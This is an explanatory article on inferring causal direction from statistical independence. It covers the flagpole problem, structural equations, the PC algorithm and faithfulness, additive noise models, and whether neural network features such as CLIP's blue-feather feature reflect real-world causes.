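# Inferring causal direction from statistical independence, and whether a model's learned features reflect true causes

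## What causal direction is and why a correlation does not show it

Causal direction is which of two variables is the cause and which is the effect. Higher altitude makes the air colder, but cooling the air does not change the altitude. The surest way to find the direction is to run an experiment. But many experiments would be unethical, impossible or too expensive, so researchers in statistics, machine learning and philosophy have looked for ways to infer the direction from observations alone.

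Philosophers usually introduce the problem with a flagpole. When a vertical pole casts a shadow on level ground, any two of the pole's height, the sun's angle and the shadow's length determine the third. *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry* (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, 2018) gives figures for an early version of the example, in which the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger used the Empire State Building. The tower is 1,454 feet high. With the sun at 60 degrees, the rule that the tangent of the angle equals height divided by shadow length gives a shadow of 839.5 feet. The same rule gives the height of 1,454 feet from the shadow and the angle. Both calculations are correct, but only the first explains its result, because the tower's height affects the length of the shadow, while the shadow has no effect on the height, which the architects chose.

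This was a problem for Carl Hempel's account of scientific explanation, the most influential of the last century. On that account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises that include a law of nature. Deducing the tower's height from its shadow meets that standard. The usual diagnosis, which Wesley Salmon (1989) gives in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, is that a flagpole causes its shadow, not the other way around. That seems right, but it leaves open what makes the flagpole the cause, and how someone who had only a list of heights, angles and lengths could find out.

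Hempel attributed the asymmetry to "pragmatics", roughly what people happen to find illuminating. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, raises two objections to a more appealing answer, that causes come before their effects. First, many datasets have no usable time order, such as national income per quarter, personality scores, brain scans with coarse timing, and measurements of any system that has settled into equilibrium. Second, if "cause" is just a name for whatever happens earlier, that doesn't explain why anyone should care which variable gets the name.

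### What "X causes Y" means

According to Woodward, X causes Y if it is possible to intervene on X and some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change made to X from outside the system that affects Y only through X, if at all. Sawing a yard off the pole shortens its shadow, but removing the shadow by screening the pole from the sun does not change the pole's height. A causal claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention, because it concerns what would happen if the intervention were made. Since intervening is itself a kind of causing, this account does not define causation in terms of something else, and Woodward does not claim that it does.

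A hard intervention takes complete control of a variable, so its usual causes no longer affect it. A soft intervention adds an outside source of variation to the variable, while its usual causes still affect it.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) express the same idea in probabilities in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. They write P(Y given do(x)) for the distribution of Y after an experimenter has forced X to take the value x. X causes Y if this distribution differs between at least two values of x. It can be quite different from P(Y given x), which is the distribution of Y in cases where X happened to be x.

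To work out what an intervention would do, researchers write a system down as structural equations. Each one gives a variable as a function of its direct causes, and the whole point of calling it structural is that it should keep holding when those causes are changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
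- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Suppose a cook connects the gas, turns the knob to 3 (high), presses the igniter and puts the meat on. The flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone fixes the flame at 1 by other means, such as burning a little kerosene. We represent this hard intervention by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the intervention changes the flame's effects and not its causes. Structural equations also differ from ordinary algebra in that they have a direction. With the meat on the grill, the last equation reduces to Meat cooked = Flame. In algebra this is equivalent to Flame = Meat cooked, but the structural equation can't be reversed, because putting well-done meat on a cold grill does not light the flame.

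A causal graph shows the same system with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here arrows run from Gas level and Igniter to Flame, and from Flame to Meat cooked. The hard intervention on Flame removes the arrows that point into it. For most real systems, each equation also needs a noise term for everything else that affects the variable.

### Dependence, independence and confounders

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. Equivalently, the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Otherwise they are dependent, or "correlated" in the loose sense common in this field.

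Salmon discusses the barometer, whose reading drops before a storm but does not cause the storm. The table gives invented figures for a rather unreliable barometer over 200 days.

| Air pressure | Reads low, storm | Reads low, no storm | Reads high, storm | Reads high, no storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| High | 2 | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| All days | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

Over all days, a storm follows 50% of low barometer readings and 20% of high ones, so the reading and the storm are dependent. On low-pressure days, a storm follows 48 of the 80 low readings and 12 of the 20 high ones, which is 60% in both cases. On high-pressure days, the rate is 10% in both cases. The reading and the storm are therefore conditionally independent given the air pressure, meaning that once the pressure is known, the reading does not help predict a storm.

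Air pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose someone forces the needle down by hand every day. Half the days still have low pressure and half have high pressure, so storms come on 35% of days, just as they would if the needle were forced up. This 35% is P(storm given do(low reading)), while the 50% in the table is P(storm given low reading).

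The number of breeding storks correlates with the number of human births across countries, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the likely confounder. They also describe how selection bias can produce a correlation without a common cause. Flat batteries and broken starter motors are presumably independent across all cars. A mechanic who looks only at cars that will not start finds them dependent, because if the battery in such a car is good, the starter is much more likely to be broken.

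Conditional independence can help identify causal direction, but it does not always settle it. If low barometer readings somehow lowered the air pressure, and low pressure then brought storms, readings and storms would still be independent given the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common cause of two effects implies the same pattern of dependence as a chain in which one variable affects the other through that same middle variable.

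### Why two variables fit both directions

If X and Y are correlated, and other knowledge has ruled out confounders, selection and feedback, then either X causes Y or Y causes X. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell which from the joint distribution, which is how often each pair of values occurs.

A correlation by itself does not show causal direction, because any joint distribution can be written as P(X)P(Y given X) or as P(Y)P(X given Y). In the bottom row of the table, a low reading and a storm occur together on a quarter of days. That is 0.5 (the share of days with low readings) times 0.5 (the share of those followed by a storm). It is also 0.35 (the share of days with storms) times about 0.71 (the share of those with a low reading). The two factorisations are always equal, so no amount of extra data can distinguish between them.

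Structural equations also exist in both directions, even though they require noise that is independent of the cause. For continuous variables, the noise term can be Y's percentile among all cases with the same X. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever X is, so the noise is independent of X, and X and the percentile together determine Y exactly. Swapping X and Y gives an equation in the other direction. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) contains a proof for discrete variables, and *CDFM* (2026) extends the percentile construction to the general case.

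An equation can fit the data and still be wrong about the cause, as the barometer example shows. Suppose a storm occurs whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5 on days with a low reading, or below 0.2 on days with a high one. This equation makes the barometer the cause of storms, and it reproduces the bottom row of the table. So does an equation that makes storms the cause of low readings, with cut-offs of 5/7 on days with a storm and 5/13 on days without one. Both equations are false, because in this example air pressure causes both the readings and the storms.

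Mooij and colleagues give the standard continuous example, a straight-line relationship with normally distributed (bell-curve) noise. In a simple instance, X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has mean 0 and variance 1. The equation X = 0.5Y + noise produces the same distribution of points if Y has variance 2 and the noise has variance 0.5. The two equations give different results only when we intervene. If we force Y to be 10, X still averages 0 under the first equation, where X is the cause, but averages 5 under the second, where Y is the cause.

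So inferring direction from correlation always requires an added assumption. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the field as the study of the consequences of interventions under assumptions that go beyond those of ordinary statistics. What follows relies mainly on two assumptions, with abbreviations taken from Woodward. Independence of unconnected causes (CSI) is the principle that variables with no causal connection, direct or through a common cause, are statistically independent. Independence of cause and mechanism (VRI) is the principle that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect, and that the mechanism stays the same when the cause changes. CSI gives the causal direction in the flagpole example because the sun's angle varies independently of the pole's height. Woodward regards both principles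 as widespread facts about the world that could have been otherwise.

### Two questions about a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. A single activation seldom means anything a person could name, so researchers look for features, which are directions or subspaces of activations that they take to represent one concept, such as snow or blue feathers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for any subspace and say its meaning needs separate evidence.

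A feature is an internal cause if changing it while keeping the input fixed would change the model's output. A world cause is a variable in the system that produced the data, where changing that variable would change other things in the system. People easily confuse the two, but knowing whether a feature is an internal cause does not settle whether it corresponds to a world cause, or vice versa.

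Confounders are also a problem inside networks. Suppose the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether a language model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. To test whether the activations cause refusals, researchers can intervene by replacing them and seeing whether refusals change. Such interventions are far easier in networks than in economies or climates.

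*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such an intervention on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The experimenters found a feature that responds to blue feathers and turned it down while the network processed a photograph of a blue jay. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a greyish relative, so the feature is an internal cause of the prediction, at least in that photograph. In nature, feather colour is an effect of the bird's species, and dyeing a jay grey does not make it a nutcracker. The network therefore computes species from colour, which is the reverse of the causal direction in nature.

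The gap is wider with snow and wolves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a simple weighted sum of the activations of an existing image network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance. Whichever activations represent snow are therefore an internal cause of the prediction. Snow itself makes the lower part of a photograph pale but has no effect on the animal's species, and a husky led onto a snowfield remains a husky. The correlation came from the choice of photographs, much as the mechanic's came from the choice of cars.

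The researchers deliberately made this classifier bad to see whether people would notice. After seeing ten predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning mentioned snow or the background. After they also saw which parts of the images the predictions depended on, 25 did.

Networks that nobody has sabotaged have a milder form of the fault. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP recognises animals fairly well in their usual surroundings but significantly worse in unusual ones, such as when a polar bear is on grass. The background probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for some CLIP models a gap remains even with the background removed.

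Conversely, a concept may be easy to read out of a network's activations, and may correspond to something important in the world, without affecting the network's output. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a simple classifier recovers a concept from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the direction the classifier uses does not reliably change the model's behavior.

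## Direction from three variables: two independent causes of one effect

When two variables are correlated, a third variable can sometimes show which of the two is the cause. This works because two causes of one effect are usually independent if nothing else connects them, while two effects of one cause are usually dependent. For example, a pole's height and the sun's angle both affect the length of the pole's shadow but are independent of each other. A barometer reading and a storm are dependent because a drop in air pressure causes both.

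CSI, the independence of unconnected causes, implies that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Woodward uses CSI to justify a rule he calls principle P. It applies to three variables, X, Y and Z, when only two causal structures are possible:

- X and Y both cause Z, or
- X and Z both cause Y.

Suppose that X and Y are independent and that Z depends on each of them. Then, according to principle P, X and Y cause Z. If X and Z were instead the two causes of Y, they would have no causal connection with each other, so by CSI they would be independent, which contradicts the assumption that Z depends on X.

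### The flagpole

Suppose someone measures the shadows of a 5-metre pole and a 10-metre pole, with the sun at 30 degrees and at 60 degrees. The tangent rule used for the Empire State Building gives the length of each shadow.

| Pole height | Sun's angle | Shadow length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30° | 8.7 m |
| 5 m | 60° | 2.9 m |
| 10 m | 30° | 17.3 m |
| 10 m | 60° | 5.8 m |

If we pick a row at random, the probability that the angle is 30 degrees is one half. It is still one half if we learn that the pole is 10 metres high, so height and angle are independent. It rises to 1 if we learn that the shadow is longer than 6 metres, so shadow and angle are dependent. Shadow and height are also dependent, since the shadows average 5.8 metres for the short pole and 11.5 metres for the tall one.

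In the usual puzzle, either height and angle cause the shadow, or shadow and angle cause the height. If shadow and angle were the two causes, CSI would require them to be independent. They are not, so height and angle cause the shadow.

The wrong structure also requires a strange coincidence. As the sun rises from 30 to 60 degrees, the tall pole's shadow shrinks from 17.3 metres to 5.8. If shadow and angle were separate causes of the height, they would have to change in step, with nothing connecting them, so that the height always stayed at 10 metres. Woodward thinks this is part of why the backwards explanation is bad.

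Principle P can give the wrong causal direction if the sample is selective. Suppose a surveyor records only shadows of 5 or 10 metres, with the same number of each at both angles. Shadow and angle are now independent, and the height depends on both, so principle P would imply that shadow and angle cause the height. The surveyor's choice of cases produced this pattern, just as the mechanic's choice of cars made batteries and starter motors dependent.

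Woodward also explains the flagpole in terms of interventions. If the pole's height and the sun's angle cause the shadow's length, then the sun's movement is a natural soft intervention on the shadow that is independent of the pole's height. Over a day the shadow's length changes a great deal while the height stays the same. This suggests, without anyone having to run an experiment, that the shadow does not cause the height.

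If shadow and angle caused the height, we would expect a way to change the height that doesn't depend on the shadow. But the only other variable is the angle, which is correlated with the shadow. In practice, the pole's maker can choose a different height. This changes the shadow too, which is further evidence that height causes shadow. Even if the maker wants a shadow of a certain length, the maker's intention, rather than the shadow, causes the height.

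### One gas law, two causal directions

For a gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature (PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant). The equation doesn't show which quantities are causes, and Woodward argues that which ones are causes depends on the apparatus.

Suppose a laboratory has rigid containers of 10 and 20 litres, each holding one mole of gas, and keeps equal numbers of each size at 300 and 600 kelvin. In the small containers, the pressure is about 2.5 atmospheres at 300 kelvin and 4.9 at 600, and in the large ones it is half that. Volume and temperature are independent, and pressure depends on both, so volume and temperature cause pressure.

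Now suppose a weight on a movable piston sets the pressure of the gas at 1 or 2 atmospheres. The gas expands or contracts until its pressure balances the load. At 300 kelvin its volume is 24.6 litres at 1 atmosphere and 12.3 litres at 2 atmospheres, and at 600 kelvin both volumes double. If the laboratory tries all four combinations of pressure and temperature equally often, pressure and temperature are independent and volume depends on both, so pressure and temperature cause volume.

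The same law holds in both cases, so the law alone does not determine the causal direction. The direction also depends on which quantities the apparatus holds fixed and which it lets vary. Some philosophers have concluded from similar examples that no single causal graph can represent the gas. Woodward agrees, but he thinks this only means that the two set-ups need different graphs. Whether a container has a movable lid is a fact about the world, just as the gas law is.

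### From three variables to many

With more variables, researchers usually replace CSI with a stronger assumption, the Causal Markov condition. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. For example, a barometer reading is independent of storms given the air pressure. The condition also covers conditional independence, which CSI does not.

The condition is plausible only if the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives a medical example in which anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. Anxiety and weight would then both seem to cause high blood pressure, but the same correlations could arise if social class caused both anxiety and high blood pressure, and anxiety itself had no effect. Leaving out an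 intermediate cause does much less harm, because it only makes an indirect effect look direct.

We can infer little from the Causal Markov condition alone, because it specifies which independences a graph requires but does not rule out extra ones. So a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independence, as Zhang and Spirtes point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*.

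Faithfulness rules out the extra independences. It is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf (2009), in *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models*, describe it as the assumption that independences do not result from specific adjustments of the parameters. With both assumptions, we can work backwards from independences to a graph.

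### The PC algorithm

The best-known procedure for this is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Zhang and Spirtes illustrate it with five variables. Contraceptive pills raise the level of a clotting chemical in the blood and prevent pregnancy. The chemical and pregnancy each promote thrombosis, which causes chest pain. Suppose a researcher knows none of this but has enough data to tell which variables are independent.

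1. **Connect everything.** Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables, which makes ten edges.
2. **Remove edges.** Test whether each pair is independent, first without conditioning on anything, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. Remove the edge as soon as a test finds independence. Chemical and pregnancy are independent given the pill. Chest pain is independent of the pill, the chemical and pregnancy given thrombosis. The pill is independent of thrombosis given both the chemical and pregnancy. Five edges remain.
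3. **Orient arrows that meet.** Look for two variables that share a neighbour but have no edge between them. Chemical and pregnancy both have an edge to thrombosis, and what made them independent was conditioning on the pill, without conditioning on thrombosis. If thrombosis caused either of them, we would have had to condition on it too. So both arrows point into thrombosis.
4. **Propagate.** The chemical and chest pain are independent given thrombosis, so their arrows do not meet there. Since the chemical's arrow points into thrombosis, the other must point out of it, towards chest pain.

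Step 3 uses much the same reasoning as principle P. Conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, even if they were independent before, so two arrows that meet at one variable produce a different pattern of dependence from chains and common causes.

### What stays undirected

In this example, the edges between the pill and the chemical and between the pill and pregnancy remain undirected. The data are compatible with three graphs. The pill may cause both, the chemical may affect pill-taking, which then affects pregnancy, or pregnancy may affect pill-taking, which then affects the chemical. The data rule out only the fourth combination, in which both arrows point into the pill.

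These three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from unconnected variables meet. Independence tests cannot distinguish the three graphs, however much data we collect on the same five variables.

A researcher can sometimes estimate an effect without knowing which graph is correct. Zhang and Spirtes note that in all three graphs, the probability of chest pain if we forced someone to have thrombosis equals the ordinary probability of chest pain among people with thrombosis.

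Measuring a third variable can also help reveal the causal direction. Papineau observes that if X and Y are correlated, something correlated with Y but not with X would show that X causes Y. For example, a gene that correlates with the chemical but not with pill-taking would show that the pill affects the chemical. With only two variables, the PC algorithm always leaves the edge undirected, so finding the direction requires assumptions about more than whether the variables are independent.

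### When effects cancel

Faithfulness can fail. Suppose X, N and M are independent random variables, and the structural equations are:

- Y = 2X + N
- Z = Y − 2X + M

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = N + M, so Z is independent of X. Yet X affects Z by two routes. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 2, which raises Z by 2, but it also lowers Z by 2 directly. An intervention on X alone therefore leaves Z unchanged. With Y held fixed, raising X by 1 lowers Z by 2.

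Given data from this system, the PC algorithm removes the edge between X and Z. Because X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, it then makes both arrows point into Y. The result is X → Y ← Z, which leaves out one arrow and reverses another. A researcher who trusted it would expect an intervention on Y to have no effect on Z, but raising Y by 1 raises Z by 1.

We can't detect the mistake from the independences, because they would be the same if X and Z really were independent causes of Y. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives another example in which a failure of faithfulness leads to a coherent but wrong graph. The usual example in the philosophical literature is the contraceptive pill, which might promote thrombosis through a clotting chemical exactly as much as it prevents thrombosis by preventing pregnancy.

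Woodward's solution to the flagpole problem does not need to assume faithfulness, because he considers only two candidate structures. We also know the formula that relates height, angle and shadow, and it rules out causal routes that cancel each other.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is too much of a coincidence. In the example, the effects cancel only if the direct effect of X on Z is exactly −2. If the strength of each effect comes from any smooth probability distribution, the probability of this is zero.

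But near-cancellation is a problem too. Suppose the direct effect is −1.95 instead, and X, N and M all have variance 1. The correlation between X and Z is then about 0.035. With 3,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level has only about an even chance of detecting it, and if the test misses it, the algorithm makes the same mistake as before. Papineau calls exact cancellation a freak, but thinks approximate cancellation is all too likely to mislead researchers working with finite samples.

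### How common near-failures are

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often this happens. They generated random causal graphs with linear effects and normally distributed noise, and drew the strength of each effect uniformly between −1 and 1. They counted a system as nearly unfaithful if any correlation or conditional correlation that should have been nonzero according to the graph was within a set threshold of zero.

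The table below shows the results for sparse graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each. The last column is a rough calculation of how many observations a correlation at the threshold needs to be significant at the 5% level.

| Threshold | Share of systems nearly unfaithful | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | 400 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | 4 million |

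The share rises with more variables or more edges. Some of these near-failures occur only because an effect is weak. In a tree, where only one path connects any two variables, effects cannot cancel, so excluding weak effects removes much of the problem. In graphs where many paths connect the same variables, strong effects can also nearly cancel, so excluding weak ones makes hardly any difference.

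A system counts toward these figures if it has even one small correlation, and the resulting error may affect only a few edges, so the figures do not mean that the PC algorithm gets 90% of graphs badly wrong. The algorithm also skips many tests. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which faithfulness fails but a related algorithm still finds the right answer, because it never runs the one misleading test. Skipping tests helps the PC algorithm only a little, however, since Uhler and colleagues found only slightly fewer near-failures when they counted just the correlations it needs to find the edges.

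The simulated rate of near-failures also depends on the choice of a uniform distribution. Near-failures are even more common than in the simulations if most real effects are weak, and rarer if most are strong.

In later simulations, reported in *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025), the PC algorithm also did poorly with larger numbers of variables, even at finding which pairs have an edge. The paper attributes this to faithfulness being less likely to hold in larger graphs.

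### Systems that keep themselves stable

The argument that exact cancellation has probability zero assumes that nothing pushes the effects towards balance. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that evolution often pushes them that way. The paper compares cancellation to rational numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, but people use rational numbers all the time because they don't choose them at random.

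Its main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. Salt water affects the slug's cells in several ways, and two ion pumps together keep the cells' internal salinity steady. Slugs whose pumps were badly matched would have died, so the survivors are disproportionately those in which the effects cancel. Internal and external salinity are therefore independent over the range of conditions the slugs normally meet, even though they are causally connected. A researcher with only the correlations would conclude that external salinity has no effect on internal salinity.

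Thermostats have a similar effect. Whether a furnace is on at a given moment affects the temperature over the next few minutes, but not the temperature much later, because the thermostat corrects for it. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij study systems like this, in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its original value.

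Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such cases should be widespread and that the usual defences of faithfulness do not cover them. But he denies that they are a problem for causal inference, because models at different time scales can each represent the system properly. For a furnace, one model might cover the next few minutes and another the whole day. This helps researchers who know which time scale their data describe, but is less useful to someone who finds that two variables are independent and does not know that anything is regulating them.

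### Detecting failures and assuming less

Some failures of faithfulness can be detected from the data. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a story in which a dog bites a right-handed terrorist, who then sets off a bomb with his left hand. The bite affects which hand he uses, but the explosion depends on whether he presses the button with either hand, so the bite makes no difference to it. Bite and explosion are therefore independent, both unconditionally and given the choice of hand. No graph of these three variables is faithful to that pattern. In a chain, the two ends should be independent only given the middle variable, and if both arrows pointed into the middle variable, the ends should be independent only without conditioning on it.

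Zhang and Spirtes prove that this kind of check always works for step 3 of the algorithm if the Causal Markov condition holds and variables joined by an arrow are never independent, whatever we condition on. They use the check in Conservative PC, a version of the algorithm that runs extra tests and leaves a direction undecided when the tests conflict. In simulations with moderate sample sizes, Conservative PC was more accurate than the original even when faithfulness held. The check cannot detect the cancellation in the example with X, Y and Z, because an arrow in that example joins two independent variables.

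*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs only a very weak form of faithfulness, and proves a limit on its expected rate of false findings for linear systems with normally distributed noise. If no variable has more than three neighbours and the tests use a 5% level, the limit is 20% plus the chance that a preliminary step misses a needed edge. The output is usually consistent with several graphs, and the limit applies to the one with the fewest false findings.

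However, the algorithm often leaves the causal direction undetermined. The researchers tried it on 10,000 measurements from a light tunnel, a physical device with 11 measured variables and a known causal graph. It did about as well overall as older methods but left many directions ambiguous. According to Jahn and colleagues, experiments on just two of the variables would have resolved most of them.

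## Direction from two variables: noise that is independent of the cause

Almost every effect has some causes that nobody measured, which its noise term represents. When we have measured only two variables but can work out the noise from the data, the noise can serve as a third variable, much as the sun's angle does in the flagpole example.

To do this, we have to assume something about how the noise enters the equation. The additive noise model assumes that

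Y = f(X) + U, with U independent of X.

Here X is the cause, f can be any function, and U is the noise. Under this model, a change in X moves the distribution of Y up or down without changing its shape. If we know f, we can recover the noise as Y − f(X).

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2008, and Mooij and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Regress Y on X, which means estimating the average of Y for each value of X.
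2. Subtract these averages from the actual values of Y. The differences are the residuals, and they estimate the noise.
3. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
4. Repeat the steps with X and Y swapped, and choose the direction in which the residuals depend less on the predictor.

For step 3, researchers usually use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect any form of dependence. Roughly, it measures whether cases with similar values of the predictor also tend to have similar residuals. Correlation cannot distinguish the two directions, because regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the predictor in both.

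### A worked example

Suppose X and U are independent, each is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and Y = X + U.

In the true direction, the average of Y for a given X is X, so the residual is U. U is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X, so it is independent of X.

In the other direction, the average of X for a given Y is Y/2, since X and U contribute equally to the sum. The residual is X − Y/2, which equals (X − U)/2. It is uncorrelated with Y, because the covariance of X + U and X − U is the variance of X minus the variance of U, which is zero. But the range of the residual depends on Y:

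| Y | Possible values of X | Possible residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 only | 0 only |

Y can be 2 only if X and U are both 1, so the backward model's residual cannot vary when Y is 2. The residual is therefore not independent of Y, and we conclude that X causes Y. Fitting a curve instead of a line would not make the backward model work. Mooij and colleagues prove that an additive noise model fits a direction only if subtracting the true average of the proposed effect, given the proposed cause, leaves a residual that is independent of that cause. Here the true average of X given Y is already the straight line Y/2.

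If X and U instead have normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the earlier straight-line example, in which an equation fits in each direction. The backward residual is still (X − U)/2, but its distribution is now the same for every value of Y, so the procedure cannot choose a direction.

In a plot of U against X, the points fill a square in the uniform case and form a round cloud in the Gaussian case. Replacing X and U by Y and the backward residual amounts to rotating the plot by 45 degrees and rescaling the axes. The rotation turns the square into a diamond, which is wide in the middle and narrow at the ends, but leaves the round cloud unchanged. Woodward adds that two means, two variances and a covariance completely describe a pair of jointly Gaussian variables. Other distributions have further features, which can carry information about direction.

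### Four models of the noise

Researchers have proved results like this for several kinds of equation, which differ in how the noise enters.

| Model | Equation | How to recover the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Y = aX + U | Y − aX |
| Additive | Y = f(X) + U | Y − f(X) |
| Post-nonlinear | Y = h(f(X) + U) | h⁻¹(Y) − f(X) |
| Varying noise | Y = f(X) + g(X)U | (Y − f(X)) / g(X) |

*Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (Chen, Sun and Du, 2025) compares these models by how the percentiles of Y move as X changes. With additive noise, all the percentiles move at the same rate. With varying noise, the rate can change with Y, but only linearly.

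**Linear models.** Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that the direction is identifiable in a linear model if at most one of X and U is Gaussian. Their model is called LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model". The backward residual and Y are both weighted sums of X and U. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that two such sums can be independent only if X and U are both Gaussian.

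To find the direction, Shimizu and colleagues used independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. Given recordings from two microphones in a room where two people are talking, it recovers the two voices by looking for weighted combinations of the recordings that are independent of each other. In the uniform example, it would separate the data into the components X and Y − X. X contains only one of these and Y contains both, so X is the cause. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, skips this analysis. For two variables, it fits a straight line in each direction and compares the residuals.

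One non-Gaussian variable is enough to identify the direction. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity* (Zhang, Zhang and Schölkopf, 2015) discusses a cause that is a mixture of two Gaussians, with Gaussian noise. Suppose X clusters around −3 and 3, with a variance of 1 in each cluster, and Y is X plus noise of variance 1. When Y is 3, X almost certainly comes from the upper cluster, so its distribution has one peak. When Y is 0, X could come from either cluster, so its distribution has two. The shape of the residual from regressing X on Y therefore depends on Y.

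**Nonlinear additive noise.** A nonlinear relationship can reveal the direction even if X and the noise U are both Gaussian. If Y = X² + U and U is small, X is near 2 or −2 when Y is 4, but near 0 when Y is 0. No function of Y plus independent noise could produce this pattern. Mooij and colleagues give an example with an invertible, S-shaped curve. The distribution of Y given X only shifts as X changes, but the distribution of X given Y changes shape as Y changes.

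Hoyer and colleagues proved that exceptions are rare. Chen and colleagues explain that, for any given curve and noise distribution, the distributions of X that also allow a backward model form a space with only three dimensions, while the space of all possible distributions of X has infinitely many dimensions. A distribution picked at random would almost never be an exception. But this defence has the same weakness as the usual defence of faithfulness, because real distributions are not picked at random. Sums of many small influences tend to be nearly Gaussian, and many relationships are nearly straight over the range that researchers observe.

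**Post-nonlinear models.** Sometimes an instrument distorts what it measures, for example by recording a logarithm. The post-nonlinear model, Y = h(f(X) + noise), represents this distortion with an invertible function h. The additive noise model is the special case in which h leaves its input unchanged. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012) estimate the model in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* by using small neural networks to search for functions that make h⁻¹(Y) − f(X) as independent of X as possible.

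They prove that if the functions and distributions are smooth and the noise can take any value, the direction is identifiable except in five cases. One is the linear Gaussian case. In the other four, the noise has one of two kinds of distribution, and the distribution of the cause and the shape of the function must also match it. In the first kind, the logarithm of the density at v has the form ae^(bv) + cv + d. This includes a Gumbel distribution, often used for extremes such as yearly flood peaks. The second kind is a generalised mixture of two exponentials. These four cases are counterexamples to an earlier theorem about independent component analysis, which implied that the Gaussian case was the only exception. If f is not invertible, the direction is always identifiable under the same assumptions.

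Here the Gaussian exception applies to the variables after we undo any distortion, so it can include variables that are not Gaussian themselves. Suppose Y is X multiplied by noise, and the logarithms of X and of the noise are both Gaussian. Neither X nor Y is Gaussian, but taking logarithms turns the equation into the earlier Gaussian example, so the model fits in both directions.

**Varying noise.** The size of the noise may also depend on the cause, as when spending varies more among rich households than among poor ones. In *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*, Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026) therefore divide each residual by the standard deviation of Y at that value of X. If the model is correct, the scaled residuals are independent of X. Citing earlier proofs, they describe the direction as identifiable "up to pathological cases".

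The uniform example is an exception. Given Y, X is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 − |Y|/2 of Y/2, so we can write X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)V, where V is uniform from −1 to 1 and independent of Y. This varying-noise model fits perfectly in the wrong direction. A researcher can therefore identify the right direction in this example by assuming additive noise, but not if they allow for varying noise. A more flexible model is more likely to be true of a given system, but it may also fit in both directions.

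These models can also orient edges that the PC algorithm leaves undirected. Zhang and Hyvärinen suggest first running a search based on conditional independence, then testing the residuals only for the graphs that remain. Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach*, orient the remaining edges one at a time. They prove that, for a broad class of additive noise models, this recovers the whole graph if the search has found the correct set of equivalent graphs.

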